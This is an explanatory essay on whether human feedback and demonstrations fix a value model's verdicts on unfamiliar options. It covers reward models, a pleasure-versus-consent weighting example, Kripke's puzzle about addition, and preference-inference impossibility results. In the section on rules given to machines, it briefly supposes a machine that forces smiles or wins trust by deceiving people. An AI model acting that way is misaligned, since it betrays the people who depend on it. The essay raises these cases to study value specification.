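# Whether human feedback and demonstrations determine value judgments about unfamiliar options

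## What feedback and demonstrations teach, and what they leave open

Value learning means training AI systems to tell better outcomes from worse ones, using evidence about what people want. The evidence comes in two main forms. *Feedback data* are human ratings of options or choices between them. *Demonstration data* are records of people doing the desired thing, or AI outputs that people have approved. Training on either produces a *value model*, which here means any learned function or disposition that ranks outcomes or actions as better or worse.

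People give feedback and demonstrations for situations they know, but a value model evaluates any option it receives, including options that no person has ever weighed. Many ways of valuing things give the same verdict on every familiar option but different verdicts on unfamiliar ones. It is therefore unclear what makes one verdict on an unfamiliar option the right one, or even what determines which verdict a given system will reach.

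### From choices to scores

The most common value model is a *reward model*, which outputs a number that developers use to train or steer another AI system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early version. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a higher numerical reward, but nobody knew how to write down the reward for a task like a backflip. Instead, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred. One neural network learned to predict these choices. A second learned to act in ways that the first scored highly, and its new attempts supplied the next clips to compare. The backflip took about an hour of human time.

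The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to option A, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person picks A over B. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead for A gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

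Training adjusts r so that the model assigns high probability to the human choices. For each recorded choice, the training program computes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and the sum of these values is the loss. If the model gave the chosen option a probability of 0.88, that pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the person had chosen the other option, the pair would add about 2.13. The program changes the model in small steps that lower the loss.

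With chatbots, the two options are usually two answers to the same prompt. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes building a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which normally scores every possible next word, with a layer that outputs one number. Developers use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot, to select the best of several answers, and to filter or grade text, which is why *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still counts reward models among the most important tools for training a language model after its first stage.

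Systems learn from demonstrations in one of two ways. In imitation, the system trains directly to reproduce what the demonstrator did. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often works this way. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a reward that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already treated this as a key difficulty.

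Even perfect data on people's choices don't fully determine the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every difference the same, so the formula predicts exactly the same choices. This gap is harmless, and Christiano and colleagues simply shifted their scores to an average of zero. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if some scoring function reproduces people's choice probabilities, then the best-fitting model recovers those probabilities for almost every pair that the data collection process would produce. The theorem doesn't cover other pairs, which is a more serious gap. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise states that learned scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

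An option is *off-distribution* when it is unlike the situations that supplied the training data. A value model's evaluations of such options are its *extrapolation*. *Underdetermination* means that several hypotheses fit all the data but differ on further cases.

### Two features that never come apart

For example, suppose a reward model scores ways of treating a person using two features, pleasure and consent, each measured from 0 to 10. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose too that the two features are equal in every option the raters see, so the people in the training data enjoy things exactly as much as they consent to them.

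The raters prefer (3,3) to (2,2) in 88% of comparisons, and their other choices follow the same pattern. An option (x,x) scores x times the sum of the two weights, so the data determine only that the weights sum to 2. The weights (1,1) fit the data. So do (2,0), under which consent doesn't matter; (0,2), under which only consent matters; and (5,−3), under which consent makes an option worse.

Now offer a new pair: (10,0), which is intense pleasure without consent, against (4,4).

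| Weights (pleasure, consent) | Scores for (3,3) and (2,2) | Scores for (10,0) and (4,4) | Predicted chance that a person picks (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 and 4 | 10 and 8 | 0.88 |
| (2, 0) | 6 and 4 | 20 and 8 | over 0.9999 |
| (0, 2) | 6 and 4 | 0 and 8 | 0.0003 |
| (5, −3) | 6 and 4 | 50 and 8 | practically 1 |

The first option comes out better under three of the weightings, and the second under (0,2). These are only four of the infinitely many weightings that sum to 2, and the second option is also better under every other one with a pleasure weight below 0.8. Since there is no neutral way to count the weightings, the three-to-one split is not a reason to prefer the first option.

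More data of the same kind does not help. For any two options (a,a) and (b,b), the difference in score is 2(a − b) under all four weightings, so they all predict the same probability for each choice and have the same loss. Ten million more comparisons would give a very precise estimate of the sum of the weights, but would not determine how that sum is split between the two features. Testing the model on comparisons held back from training would not expose the problem either, because the two features are equal in those options too.

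If raters also compared (10,0) with (4,4) many times and nearly always chose (4,4), their choices would eliminate three of the four weightings, leaving (0,2). But a value model outside this family could still fit. One such model scores each option at twice the smaller of its two features, so that pleasure without consent is worthless and so is consent without pleasure. It fits the original data perfectly because the two features of each option there are equal, and like (0,2), it ranks (4,4) above (10,0). The two differ on (0,10) and (4,4), since (0,2) ranks (0,10) higher and the other model ranks (4,4) higher.

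Mathematical work on reward learning reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the artificial coincidence. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised the reward functions that remain compatible with various kinds of data even when the data are infinite. They point out that the ambiguity is often harmless, since all the remaining candidates may lead to the same behaviour in the setting where a developer will use them. But this depends on the setting staying the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal chance. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes give the action the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so a demonstrator would find it equally appealing under either candidate. If the world changes so that the action always leads to the second outcome, its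 value is 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for demonstrations. Where the consequences of actions differ between training and use, for any average values one chooses for those actions, some reward fits the demonstrations perfectly and assigns those values. The result assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, and it does not hold for every kind of data. Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour constrain the reward much more. Given unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch, and human errors of exactly the assumed form, they leave the reward undetermined only for events that cannot happen in the training environment, though such events are clearly off-distribution.

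### What breaks the tie

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it pick one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. No learner could go beyond its data without one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of points that fall on a straight line. A high-degree polynomial can pass through all of them in countless wiggly ways. With a penalty that grows with the power of each term, the best fit is the straight line, but the wiggly curves remain available if later points call for them. Wilson argues that a flexible model with a mild preference for simplicity is a good general recipe, and for many prediction problems it is.

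In the pleasure and consent example, a natural rule of this sort is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares. The sums are 2 for (1,1), 4 for (2,0) and (0,2), and 34 for (5,−3), and (1,1) has the smallest sum of any point on the line. So the learner returns (1,1) and prefers intense pleasure without consent. This preference comes from the rule, because the raters' feedback gives no reason to choose (1,1) over (0,2).

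The rule can operate without anyone writing it down. Ordinary training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and because the two features are always equal here, each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts at (0,0) ends at (1,1), while training that starts at (−1,1) ends at (0,2), which gives the opposite verdict on the new pair. The starting point also affects the result in linear regression when there are too few data points to determine the weights. Training then ends at the fitting solution closest to where it started, as *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) explains. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) adds that a well-chosen starting point can lead to any fitting solution selected in advance.

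"Smallest" also depends on the units. If we record consent from 0 to 100 and leave pleasure on its old scale, a given consent weight has ten times the effect, so the smallest-weights rule shifts nearly all the value onto consent. Converted back to the old scale, the weights are roughly (0.02, 1.98), which favour (4,4) by a wide margin, so changing the units alone has reversed the moral verdict. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that writing a model's parameters in another form changes which solution training selects.

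Real networks have billions of weights, so nobody can work out the full set of equally good solutions, but its effects are visible. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The models in each group did equally well on held-back data similar to their training data, but diverged on tests built to resemble real use, in fields including medical imaging and language processing. For reward models, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten copies on the same data with the same settings, and the copies gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. This example doesn't show that the copies have different preferences,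 which are what matter here, because ten models can disagree about a single score and still agree about every comparison between answers.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models on the same human preferences with the same settings, changing only the underlying language model. The reward models then ranked one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. Those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models tended to favour words about love and relationships. The difference was already present in the underlying language models. This kind of inductive bias, which a language model acquires from the text it first learned and brings to later training, is called a *pretraining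 prior*.

This result only partly parallels the worked example, where extra data of the same kind could never separate the hypotheses. The gap Christian and colleagues measured between models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed as training went on, though offsetting it seemed to take roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Some of what they measured may therefore reflect a shortage of data, which more comparisons could fix. But models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and one-word answers cover only a small part of what people value.

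### Three questions

It is easy to run together three questions about (10,0) and (4,4).

One question is which hypothesis the learner picks. Researchers can answer this experimentally by training the model, showing it options that separate the features, and recording which it prefers. Someone could be certain that a learner will return (1,1) without knowing whether that is good.

A separate question is whether there is any fact about which verdicts the people who supplied the data would endorse. Call those verdicts, if they exist, the *intended extrapolation*. They plainly exist for pleasure and consent, because most people have firm views on these that the raters had no occasion to express. For a good that nobody has encountered, it is less obvious that people have a view, and some think the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules suggests that no fact ever settles how to apply a rule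 to a new case. The usual methods assume that the intended extrapolation exists. Pukdee and colleagues observe that standard analyses of the Bradley-Terry model assume that true scores exist, but no set of scores can represent the choices of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, which is impossible for an option about which nobody has a preference.

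Even if there is a fact about how much people value an unfamiliar option, they may misreport it. Asking them is the obvious way to settle what existing data leave open, but they then have to judge something outside their experience, often through an *affective forecast*, a prediction of how a future circumstance will make them feel. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors average out over many answers, but if raters misjudge an unfamiliar option in the same direction, more answers only make the model more confident in the wrong weights.

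Ten cases bear on these questions. Kripke's puzzle about addition raises doubts about whether there is an intended extrapolation at all, and work on inferring what people want from what they do shows how far behaviour alone can settle what that extrapolation is. Four sets of experiments concern which extrapolation learners actually pick: agents trained in mazes, models of a user's choices that mix values with surface features, language models fine-tuned on one value, and models that might be pleasing a grader or serving a user. The experience machine, a thought experiment about a life of simulated pleasure, bears on the structure of human values and whether it extends to new combinations of familiar goods. Judgments of simulated behaviour and forecasts of circumstances people haven't lived through bear on how useful it is to ask people. Tests on options that no human has judged address how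 anyone could check a value model's extrapolation.

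## Kripke's puzzle about addition and verdicts on new cases

Looking for the intended way to extend a word like "harm" to new cases makes sense only if something already settles how the word applies to cases nobody has considered. Saul Kripke asked whether anything settles this for any word in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. His main example was "plus", a word whose application seems as settled as any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), last revised in November 2026, presents his argument and four decades of replies.

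Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary, but everyone has some such limit, because nobody can work through all the sums.) Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that until now she has used "plus" to mean *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Jones's past sums all fit quus and addition equally well. If she meant quus, carrying on as before means answering 5. Kripke grants that this suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. The challenge is to say which fact.

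The weightings (1,1) and (0,2) tied on the raters' comparisons in much the same way, but only in the data, because the raters had views about consent that nobody had recorded. Kripke's sceptic lets Jones go far beyond the record of her sums, remember everything perfectly, and inspect every fact about her behaviour and her mind. If she still finds nothing that makes it true that she meant addition rather than quus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. The same reasoning will apply tomorrow to what she means today, so by this argument nobody ever means anything by any word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way to avoid it.

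Jones might reply that she learned a general method rather than a list of sums, perhaps to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But the word "count" raises the same problem, because she may have meant an operation that matches counting until a heap has 57 things in it and then gives 5. A mental picture of adding doesn't help either, because she could apply it in more than one way.

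Kripke sets two conditions on the fact that Jones cites. It must determine the correct answer to every sum, including 125 for 68 + 57, and it must show why she is justified in giving that answer. In *Kripkenstein's Monster*, Lawson (2025) divides the demand into four parts: the fact must cover any possible sum, Jones must have access to it, it must guide her answers, and it must allow for some of her answers to be wrong.

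### Dispositions

The most popular candidate is Jones's *disposition*, meaning how she would respond if asked. On this view, called dispositionalism, she means addition because she would answer with the sum, even for numbers nobody has asked her to add. This view would also suit value learning best, because feedback data are a sample of people's dispositions to choose. If dispositions determine what people mean by "better", enough choices of the right kind would reveal that meaning.

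One of Kripke's three objections is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer with their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and then her dispositions fit both functions.

Another objection is that people's dispositions include systematic mistakes. Smith regularly forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and has made a mistake. But if her dispositions settle what she means, she means some other function for which 28 is correct, and nobody can ever be systematically wrong. The same problem arises with a rater who reliably prefers the longer of two chatbot answers. Either she values length or length misleads her, and her choices are consistent with both explanations.

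The remaining objection, the most disputed of the three, is that a disposition is a fact about what Jones will say, while the meaning of "plus" bears on what she ought to say. Several philosophers deny that meaning creates obligations of its own, and hold that it only makes some answers correct and others incorrect. But the objections about finitude and error assume only that answers can be correct or incorrect, so dispositionalists have to answer them even if these philosophers are right.

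### Attempts to rule out quus

Some dispositionalists appeal to what Jones would do under idealised conditions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that a fragile glass would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Jones is likewise disposed to give the right sum for numbers she could never read. Paul Boghossian replies that we can imagine the glass there without changing it, but Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

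Jared Warren's 2020 version allows for mistakes by saying that Jones means addition if she answers with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, those in which she is not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed Jones who always gives the sum might still mean some quus-like function and be wrong every time. Excluding that possibility seems to require adding to the definition of "normal" that Jones means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. A dispositionalist could deny that anyone is clear-headed, consistent and always wrong about her own meaning. That denial is fairly plausible for "plus" but less so for "fair", since whole societies have been clear-headed and consistent about practices that their descendants think unjust.

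In 1983, David Lewis proposed instead that a word refers to the most *natural* property that fits its use, meaning the one whose instances really resemble each other. This also handles Nelson Goodman's puzzle, in which something is *grue* if it is green before some future date and blue from then on. Everything we have called "green" so far fits grue too, but green is the more natural property, so "green" means green. Addition is likewise more natural than quus because, as Lewis put it, "quadding is worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones.

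Naturalness here is supposed to help make it true that Jones means addition, rather than provide evidence that she does. Whether neural networks prefer simple hypotheses is a separate question. Critics doubt that the notion of naturalness carries over from physical properties to mathematical functions. They add that Jones knows what she means without first working out which function is most natural. James Shaw (2023) keeps Lewis's idea without the metaphysics. On his view, "plus" means addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the clearly good uses, in the everyday sense of "regular".

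A third group of philosophers denies that meaning needs explaining in other terms. On their view, it is a basic fact about Jones that she means addition, and this fact can't be reduced to facts about her behaviour or her brain. Kripke thought this desperate, because it leaves the basic fact a mystery. Boghossian and Colin McGinn answer that he never showed what is wrong with such facts. The view allows an intended extrapolation to exist when we try to learn someone's values from data. But Boghossian also argues that if meanings are determinate, then facts described without mentioning meaning don't determine them, so a complete record of someone's choices and brain states would still not logically fix what she meant.

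On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke describes when people are entitled to say that Jones means addition, and gives up the search for a fact inside her that settles it. They are entitled to say so when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and her mistakes are not bizarre. Judging people this way is useful because, for example, someone who wants five apples needs to know which grocers count as everyone else does.

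The same doubt applies to this answer. If nothing makes it true that Jones follows one rule and not another, it is hard to see what makes it true that the community follows the rule "say that Jones means addition only when she agrees with us". The community has also done only finitely many sums, so its agreed answers fit quus-like functions as well as Jones's answers do. And on a case that nobody has considered, there is no agreement yet for a newcomer to match. George Wilson reads Kripke as accepting this last point and holding that people settle what they mean by an expression only over time. If that is right, people have yet to settle how a value word is meant to extend to a truly new case, so nobody can find the intended extrapolation in advance.

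### From "plus" to "harm"

Consider two rules for using the word "harm". Under the experience rule, an act harms someone if it makes their life feel worse to them. Under the wishes rule, an act harms someone if it goes against what they want for their own life. Both rules count a broken leg, a burnt house and a poisoned well as harms. Suppose a doctor secretly erases, without trace, a patient's memory of a friend who died. The patient feels better and never finds out. This is harm under the wishes rule but not under the experience rule.

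Anna has judged a thousand ordinary cases, and both rules fit all of her judgments. Someone who has only those judgments cannot know which rule she follows, but there may still be a definite answer. Perhaps Anna would immediately condemn the doctor, and would have done so at any time in the past ten years. In that case, asking her about the doctor would be enough to find out which of the two rules she follows.

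Kripke's sceptic goes beyond the claim about knowledge and argues that nothing about Anna determines which rule she follows. Her instant condemnation of the doctor would not refute this, since the sceptic will ask why that reaction accords with what she meant by "harm" all along and isn't a slip or a change of meaning. Lawson gives a reason not to infer the sceptic's claim from the claim about knowledge. She suggests that a mind might hold one end of a rail that really runs to infinity, without seeing where the rail goes. The person might then be unsure which rule she has grasped, even though she has grasped a particular one.

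A developer should collect better data if Anna follows a definite rule that the existing data don't reveal. But if nothing settles which rule she follows, there is no correct answer about the doctor for a value model to learn, and its output reflects a choice that somebody made, perhaps without noticing, in designing or training it.

Even without general scepticism about meaning, existing moral concepts may be undefined in some situations. Anna may hesitate about the doctor, and her answer may depend on whether she hears the story from the patient's side or the doctor's. If so, her understanding of "harm" may settle the thousand ordinary cases but leave this one open, even if the meaning of "plus" is perfectly determinate.

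Replies that work against quus can fail here. Lewis and Shaw both rely on quus being a ridiculous hypothesis, but the experience rule and the wishes rule are not ridiculous, and each continues from the familiar cases in a regular way. The same is true of rival rules for "fair". When two people do equal work, dividing the pay equally and dividing it by contribution give the same result. When one does twice as much, the results differ, and both principles have sincere defenders. Appealing to naturalness may rule out a rule like "divide equally until the year 2050, then give everything to the taller person", but it is unlikely to settle the choice between equality and contribution. So the hypotheses that should worry a developer are mostly ones that philosophers already take seriously, and the best answers to Kripke do not rule these out.

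### Agreement on new sums and on new moral cases

One objection to Kripke's argument is that people do new sums every day and nearly always agree. If past use never determined the answers to new sums, one might expect somebody to say that 68 + 57 is 5.

Agreement doesn't refute the sceptic, who can say that everyone has shared a quus-like function that differs from addition at some number nobody has reached. But it shows that people can learn from a limited set of examples, and predict each other very well on new ones, without first solving Kripke's puzzle. This is enough to rebut some quick arguments about machines. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that teaching a system a rule like "avoid harm" requires comprehensive examples, that producing them requires complete knowledge of the rule in every context, and that perfect safety through machine learning is therefore "logically impossible".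 If a learner needed comprehensive examples, no child could learn to add. Learners go beyond their examples because they have an inductive bias, and human children mostly share one. The argument is somewhat easier to defend because it concerns only perfect safety, but people don't add perfectly either.

New moral cases often resemble new sums. If a chemist invents a poison tomorrow, nobody will need to debate whether slipping it into someone's tea is harmful, because everything that matters about the act is familiar.

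A sum can also be worked out in several ways. Jones can get from 68 + 57 to 125 by adding in columns, by adding 50 and then 7, or by adding 70 and taking away 2. If two methods give different answers, at least one contains a mistake that she can find. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that factual truths in general are connected like this, so that a truth missing from a list often follows from the others. For example, if New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York. A language model could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in its training data. Queloz then draws on philosophers who think there are several basic values that can conflict, and argues that truths about what is good or right are largely unsystematic, so a verdict missing from the data may not follow from the verdicts in it.

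*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputes this diagnosis and attributes the failure to AI architectures that don't make systematic recombination necessary in any domain. Both accounts could be right. A system with a better architecture might recombine everything it has learned about harm without error and still reach opposite verdicts on the doctor, one based on the patient's comfort and the other on the patient's wishes.

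So people mostly agree on new moral cases where the features they care about still occur together. They agree less where those features separate, which is where a value model most needs guidance. People do settle some of these disagreements. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, describe the flying wedge in American football, in which a team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. The tactic was legal and effective, but it was also dangerous and dull to watch, and the sport banned it. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued skill and flair until the wedge threatened them. One could say that the spirit of the game had always excluded the wedge, or that the ban was a decision about what the game would be from then on. The episode fits both descriptions, and in either case nobody had written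 the verdict down before the wedge appeared.

### Rules given to machines

Badea and Artus use the wedge to illustrate what they call the Interpretation Problem. Any rule or goal people give a machine has endlessly many readings, some of which fit the wording but not what people wanted. A machine told to make people happy might paralyse their faces into smiles, and one told not to harm anyone might invent a new kind of action that causes a kind of harm nobody had thought of. Adding more rules doesn't help, because those need interpreting too, and the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar problem at two stages. People write vague or inconsistent rules, and even well-formed rules can be read differently in different contexts.

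The smiling faces are a weaker case than Kripke's because there is an intended verdict, which the machine misses. Everyone knows that this is not what "happy" was supposed to mean. Badea and Artus propose to address this by giving the machine values such as honesty or being trusted, and by correcting its character after seeing how it behaves. By their own premise, these values also need interpreting, and a machine could win trust by deceiving people. Correction is more promising, but it applies only to behaviour that someone has observed and can judge.

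Another dispute is whether a machine can follow a rule at all. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that a machine could produce every sum correctly without following the rule for addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others evaluate and correct you. Seo and Thorson's *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, which also applies Wittgenstein's ideas to moral rules encoded in software, treats people and ordinary computers under the same general thesis about computation. This dispute matters little for predicting what a value model will do, since a developer can run the model and see what verdict it gives on the doctor. Kripke's puzzle bears on what would make that verdict correct.

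Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, tried to turn the puzzle into a test for language models. They argue that good results on a fixed set of new questions don't show that a model has learned a principle, since the new answers only make a finite record slightly longer. They propose checking separately whether a model can state a general rule and whether it can keep applying that rule as cases become less familiar.

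One task used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In an example, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then use its own formula on a matching problem about a laboratory selling ceramic blanks. When two Qwen3 models solved the second problem directly, the larger scored 91.6% and the smaller 90.2%. When they had to use their own formula, the scores were 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger and more awkward numbers, these fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Of the 191 formulas the larger model wrote correctly, it applied 181 correctly to the ordinary numbers but only 90 to the hardest ones.

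In another task, the models received an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write out each step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Correct answers were poor evidence that a model had used the procedure, since only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. Results were similar in a geometry task, where models had to apply a given criterion, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line. Llama-3.1-70B reached the right yes-or-no answer with valid steps in 69% of problems, and OLMo-2-32B did so in under 18%.

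These failures could be examples of quus, but they could also be Smith's kind of error. A person who adds 35-digit numbers by hand will make slips, and nobody infers that she means something else by "plus". Barman and colleagues suggest that a rule-follower should get gradually worse, while a system that has only learned local patterns should fail suddenly. By that standard the results are mixed. If Qwen3-32B had a constant chance of a slip at each digit, its 90% accuracy at five digits would fall to about 48% at 35, not far above the 39% it scored. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, which scored zero. Both are also open models from 2024 and 2025, working without a calculator, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

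The resemblance to quus is clearer in models that Barman and colleagues trained on addition themselves. A small Qwen3 model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got 76% of sums in that range right and none with 21 digits or more. They then trained it with extra position markers that showed which digits belonged in the same column, but not how to add or carry. Its accuracy rose to 92% within the training range, 73% at 21 or 22 digits, and 34% at 23 or 24. The examples still stopped at 20 digits, so they favoured addition over its rivals no more than before. Barman and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mostly from the inductive bias the markers introduced.

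No version of the test could satisfy Kripke's sceptic, because a model that passes at 35 digits may fail at 36. The test is still useful for catching a model whose rule breaks down within the tested range. But it needs correct answers to check against, and Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because the correct extension of each rule is known independently of the models. To run the same test on "harm", someone would first have to write down the right answer about the doctor who erases memories.

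## Inferring what people want from what they do

Suppose that Anna does follow one definite rule for "harm". A developer who tries to work out the rule from her actions has to decide which of them express it and which are slips. The same difficulty arises in chess. Vera moves her queen to a square where her opponent can take it for nothing, and she loses the game. Most people would say that she wanted to win and made a mistake, but someone who wanted to lose could have made the same move on purpose.

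*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even complete knowledge of Vera's behaviour would not settle which account is right.

### When the person makes no mistakes

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, but even then many reward functions fit it. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every behaviour is equally good under it.

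Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between harmless and serious ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each is harmless. The serious ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, it values y, and the experimenter can use the distances to estimate roughly how much.

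An experimenter with full control of the environment could measure every reward as precisely as they liked. They would first find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. They would then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best or worst state, adjusting the odds each round. If the agent is indifferent between a state y and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state and a 70% chance of the worst, then y is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round halves the range of possible values for every remaining state at once, so ten rounds measure them all to within a thousandth.

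Nobody can rearrange the world this freely, but less control may be enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing the agent in two environments is typically enough if the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the observer doesn't know this.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their model has three parts. A reward R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A policy π specifies what the person does in each situation. A planner p turns a reward into a policy, and includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward fit the person if

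p(R) = π

*Theorem.* For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Then p(R) = π, whatever R is.

Behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward. The planner in the proof is strange, but more realistic planners also fail to settle what Vera wants. She may want to win but overlook threats when she is short of time, or she may want to lose without anyone noticing and play well for long enough to make the defeat look honest. Her good moves, her groan when she loses her queen, and her later remark that she wanted to win are consistent with both explanations.

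More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole of π, including what Vera would do in positions she will never reach. In the pleasure and consent example, raters could eliminate some of the weightings by comparing (10,0) with (4,4). Here the observer already knows how Vera would answer every such question, and the ambiguity remains. Changing the environment, which worked for Amin and Singh, doesn't remove it either, because Vera could be making mistakes in the new environment too.

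### Three pairs that fit everyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy whatsoever. They call these pairs degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | Resulting account of Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and just makes her moves |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to put her queen on that square, and succeeded |
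| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates every move she makes, and always makes the one she hates most |

An assistant that believed the greedy account would help Vera give her queen away. If it believed the anti-greedy account, it would try to stop her from doing anything she chose.

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed, and reversing both signs of any pair gives another pair that produces the same behaviour. Let −p be the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. So if Vera's behaviour fits "wants to win, with certain weaknesses", it also fits "wants to lose, but works against her own wishes, with the same weaknesses".

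### The cost of guessing wrong

An assistant's *regret* is the most reward it could have obtained for the person minus the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). For any plan the assistant follows, there is a possible reward function under which the assistant's regret is at least half the worst regret that any plan could have.

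The proof uses sign reversal again. Suppose the plan earns V under reward R, where the best possible plan earns M and the worst earns m. Its regret is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the plan earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. When R is the reward for which M − m is largest, that difference is the worst regret possible, so the plan's regret under either R or −R is at least half the worst possible.

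Suppose an assistant can steer Vera's game to a win, a draw or a loss. If she wants to win, these outcomes are worth 1, 0 and −1 to her, and if she wants to lose, the values are reversed. Steering to a win has a regret of 0 or 2, depending on what she wants. Steering to a draw has a regret of 1 either way, and no plan can guarantee a lower regret.

This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't take probabilities into account. If there is a 99% chance that Vera wants to win, the expected regret of helping her win is only 0.02. But her behaviour alone can't establish the 99%, because calculating how likely that behaviour is given some reward requires already having probabilities for the different planners.

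### Why short programs do not settle it

Occam's razor is a common source of such probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Adding a short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward", to the simplest pair that fits Vera produces her policy π. Another short instruction turns π into the indifferent planner, and a reward of zero adds almost no length. The greedy pair is just as easy to build, since its reward only has to check whether an action is the one that π selects. All three degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of a pair also changes its length by at most a small constant. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

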